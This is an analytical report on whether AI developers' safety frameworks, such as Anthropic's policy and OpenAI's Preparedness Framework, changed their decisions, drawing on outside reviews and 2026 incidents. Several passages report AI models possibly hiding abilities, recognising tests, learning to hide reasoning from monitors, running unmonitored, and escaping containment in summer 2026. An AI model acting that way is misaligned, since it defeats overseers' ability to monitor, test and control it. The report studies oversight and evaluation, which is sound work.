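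Wang and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of the pledges. They recommend that signatories of future pledges report on what they did, partly to clarify whether they would have acted differently without the commitment.

The scores are still a useful baseline. The evidence behind them ends three weeks before President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and a year before California's SB 53 took effect. Anyone who repeated the exercise now and found higher scores would have to work out how much of the rise came from companies obeying the law.

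### How many companies published a framework

Twenty companies eventually made the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, with Anthropic the first and 11 others following it. Some of those 12 may not have signed the pledge, so by their count at least eight signatories had no comparable framework a year after the February 2025 deadline.

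The number has probably risen, but a higher count would be weaker evidence of the pledge's effect now that California law and the EU code also call for frameworks.

A count also doesn't distinguish detailed frameworks from vague ones. Williams and Freund examined the contents of Anthropic's revised policy and found that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they concluded that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

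### What outside reviewers could check

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has checked some of that work. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In June METR (2026) summarised its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5. In the autumn it published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions, and the other review, in November, covered automated research again.

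| | What METR could see | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| METR, May | The report and some non-public material | The report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| METR, June | The model, through the interface that customers' software uses, and a little company information | Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | The internal version of the August report, and nothing else | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
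| METR, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating in October, but that is weak evidence that the framework works. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, it would have been low under a much weaker policy too. The risk could also rise with the next model even if Anthropic followed every rule in the framework.

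Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic lists related weaknesses in the report: its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The internal version also gave METR a worse impression of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence did, because it contained examples the company had withheld from the public.

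Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. However, METR called the review "relatively lightweight" and had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators.

Wider access came with more redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern. METR listed in general terms what it couldn't discuss. Outsiders can now rely on a better-informed opinion, but they can't check the reasoning behind it.

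Anthropic has also reported its own failures. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several more admissions. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking from people who monitor it.

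Disclosures like these are good evidence that the reporting is more than publicity, since a company seeking only good publicity would be unlikely to publish them. They are also evidence that safeguards can fail for months even at a company with unusually detailed rules about them.

This report has no comparable series of outside reviews for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so Anthropic's lapses don't show that it performed worst. They may be known simply because Anthropic allowed outsiders to review its work.

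### Safeguards against biological weapons

The first decision worth testing against rival explanations dates from May 2025, when Anthropic switched on the third level of safeguards in its policy.

According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later revision, described how much effort it took to develop these protections under the old rules. Staff had a known specification and a deadline that depended on the next model's abilities. The filters would plausibly have arrived later, or in a weaker form, if nobody had written down the specification and deadline.

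But in an October 2026 statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's biological safeguards are strong because it saw worrying results in trials of how much its models helped people, and blocked possible attempts to misuse the models. A company with those results might have built filters without any policy. It is hard to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the results, because the policy is also a reason to run such trials.

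Other explanations seem weaker. The White House was hostile to AI regulation in May 2025, so federal pressure probably wasn't decisive. Fear of liability may have contributed, since a company would not want a court to examine how its chatbot helped with an attack. Saving money wasn't the motive. Amodei counts the safeguards among decisions that were "very costly to us commercially", although Anthropic's policy describes the third level as affordable. Both could be true if the filters are cheap to run but deter some customers who do legitimate biological work.

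The framework probably affected the timing and design of these safeguards more than whether Anthropic had any. Even that effect went both ways, because the company loosened the level's security requirement in the same month.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. This looks like a safety framework changing what a developer did, because Anthropic found a dangerous ability and held back a product it could have sold.

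Yet the written policy can't have required it, at least not through a threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had rewritten the policy in February, and Williams and Freund note that the new version dropped the references to cyber operations. Even the old version had listed them only as a capability under "active assessment", not as a formal risk category.

That phrase may still matter, because a company that has promised to keep assessing its models' hacking skills needs staff and tests to do it, and the staff can keep using those tests to find problems after the promise is removed from the policy. If that happened here, the framework helped Anthropic discover the problem but left it free to decide how to respond. This is an inference from the dates and texts, and Anthropic's internal records could easily contradict it.

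Amodei lists the delay to Mythos among Anthropic's expensive safety decisions. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also concedes that people could suggest ulterior motives for each decision on the list. Mowshowitz doesn't see nefarious schemes, but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to act as it did.

For Mythos, several other motives are plausible:

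- Publicity. Few advertisements for a model are better than the news that it is too powerful for general sale.
- Liability. If criminals had used Mythos to break into a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would have asked why Anthropic released it before anyone could fix the flaws.
- Cost. A developer that is short of computing power may prefer to serve a few large customers first. No public evidence shows that this was the reason here.
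- Government pressure. Trump didn't sign the order on pre-release reviews until June, so it can't have compelled a decision in April. Officials may have made their views known privately.

The way the restriction ended could have helped show whether Anthropic limited access for safety or because it lacked computing power. Access should have widened as software companies repaired the flaws if the reason was safety, or as Anthropic acquired more computing power if that was the constraint. But by June the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the successor, Mythos 5, which makes Anthropic's own preferences hard to observe from then on.

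### The pause on Astra

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model is more closely tied to a written threshold. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reached this view after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. According to *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (ANI, 2026), it paused some internal activities, tightened security, expanded its tests and planned further testing with government agencies and safety groups.

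Eleven days later OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the July break-in at Hugging Face and, "separately", the early evidence about Astra. The press mostly emphasised the break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI was overhauling its research and training systems after the attack caught its officials unaware. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) gives the same explanation in its headline.

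The plan of 18 August covers the security of research environments, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research. These measures make sense as a response to models that escaped from a test, but they have less to do with the danger that a customer might use Astra for hacking. The break-in therefore seems to explain the broader slowdown better than the framework does. The framework better explains why OpenAI had singled out Astra on 7 August, before that model was known to have harmed anyone.

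Government pressure makes it harder to attribute even the earlier decision to OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and it announced its concerns about Astra three days after officials went through their review framework with selected companies. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) also mentions that Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to look careful, whatever its rules required.

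A comparison with Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and reward, after the summer's incidents. OpenAI had a framework with a Critical threshold, while Anthropic had, six months earlier, withdrawn its promise to pause. If companies with such different commitments respond similarly to similar accidents, the accidents probably matter more than the commitments. However, one company may have copied the other, and two companies are a very small sample.

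### Reporting, testing, security and halting

Frameworks seem to have affected reporting most, but that effect is now hard to separate from the effect of the law. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information that California and the EU expect companies to give regulators anyway. Under its policy, Anthropic also publishes much of this information, so people outside government can read it.

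Anthropic's framework may have been only one of several reasons for a recent disclosure. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the framework's threshold for automated research. Five days earlier, METR had published its view that the July models might already have crossed that threshold. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to disclose.

Declaring that a threshold had been met had also become less expensive. Anthropic argued in February that its old rules gave it an incentive not to declare this, because a declaration would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new rules a declaration triggers much cheaper duties, and nine months later Anthropic made one. That fits the company's argument, though one case can't confirm it. It also suggests a trade-off for anyone writing a framework, since stricter consequences make a company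 less willing to admit that a threshold has been met.

Testing has continued through every change of policy, but the tests are becoming less informative. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do, so it had to rely partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it. The security blogger who read the August risk report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were also no longer hard enough. If a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly less capable one, safeguards that depend on its result won't take effect reliably.

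One of Anthropic's security commitments is a fairly clear example of a commitment that failed to bind. Its old policy required a higher standard, intended to stop governments from stealing model weights, for more dangerous future models. In February, before meeting that standard, Anthropic moved it to its recommendations for the whole industry. The company kept the protections it had already built, a point Williams and Freund stress. This matches a pattern in which companies maintain existing safeguards but drop ones they have only promised.

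Companies can also have good security that isn't publicly visible, so the low scores from 2024 don't prove that they neglected it. The containment failures of summer 2026 are stronger evidence of weak security, although they involved models escaping rather than theft.

The evidence that frameworks make developers halt work is the weakest. Astra is the closest case to a halt caused by a written threshold, but OpenAI paused only some of its work and released the model in September. In November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run, but no rule required it. Williams and Freund say they had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause even under the old policy. They also find it unclear whether the company would stop if it couldn't meet the modest commitments that remain.

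They still regret the loss of the promise, because it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation. This is reasonable, since a promise that a company would probably break can still influence the company if breaking it openly would be embarrassing enough.

### How to measure what would have happened anyway

A better study would need to estimate what companies would have done without the framework. The simplest option is to compare companies that signed a pledge with similar ones that didn't, before and after the pledge. For example, suppose signatories' average score on Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators rose from 12 to 18, while the other companies' average rose from 9 to 13. The pledge's estimated effect would be about two points, because signatories gained six and the others gained four without signing.

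This takes only archived public documents. But a company may sign because it already plans to do the work, in which case even those two points would overstate the effect. There are also very few frontier developers, and since 2026 the same laws have applied to many of them whether they signed or not.

Researchers could instead study what happens after a company deletes a commitment. Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, while OpenAI kept a cybersecurity category in its framework. If Anthropic's cyber safeguards then weakened compared with OpenAI's, the deleted text had probably helped keep them in place. The limited release of Mythos two months later is one piece of evidence that the text had no such effect.

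Researchers could also compare models just above and just below a threshold. Their abilities should be nearly the same, so a large difference in their safeguards would suggest that the rule caused it. This method works for exam pass marks because students can't choose their own scores, but a developer helps decide whether its model has crossed the threshold. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic, just under the threshold of 2, may be a coincidence, but researchers would want to know how often a company's models land just below its thresholds.

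The most direct method would be to record decisions as companies make them. Before the results of a safety test came back, an outside evaluator could ask the managers responsible for a launch to write down what they would do for each possible result, first under the framework and then if it didn't exist. The evaluator would seal the answers and later compare them with what happened. Managers might still flatter themselves or the policy, but their answers, unlike Amodei's list or any other explanation a company gives afterwards, would be written before they knew which answer was convenient.

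Such a study is more feasible than it was a year ago, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The findings could be useful even if redacted. An evaluator could withhold every technical detail and still report, for example, that the framework changed the dates of three out of twelve launches and stopped none.

A more basic problem, according to Cotra, is that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator could therefore show that a framework delayed a launch by a month, but not whether the delay made anyone safer.
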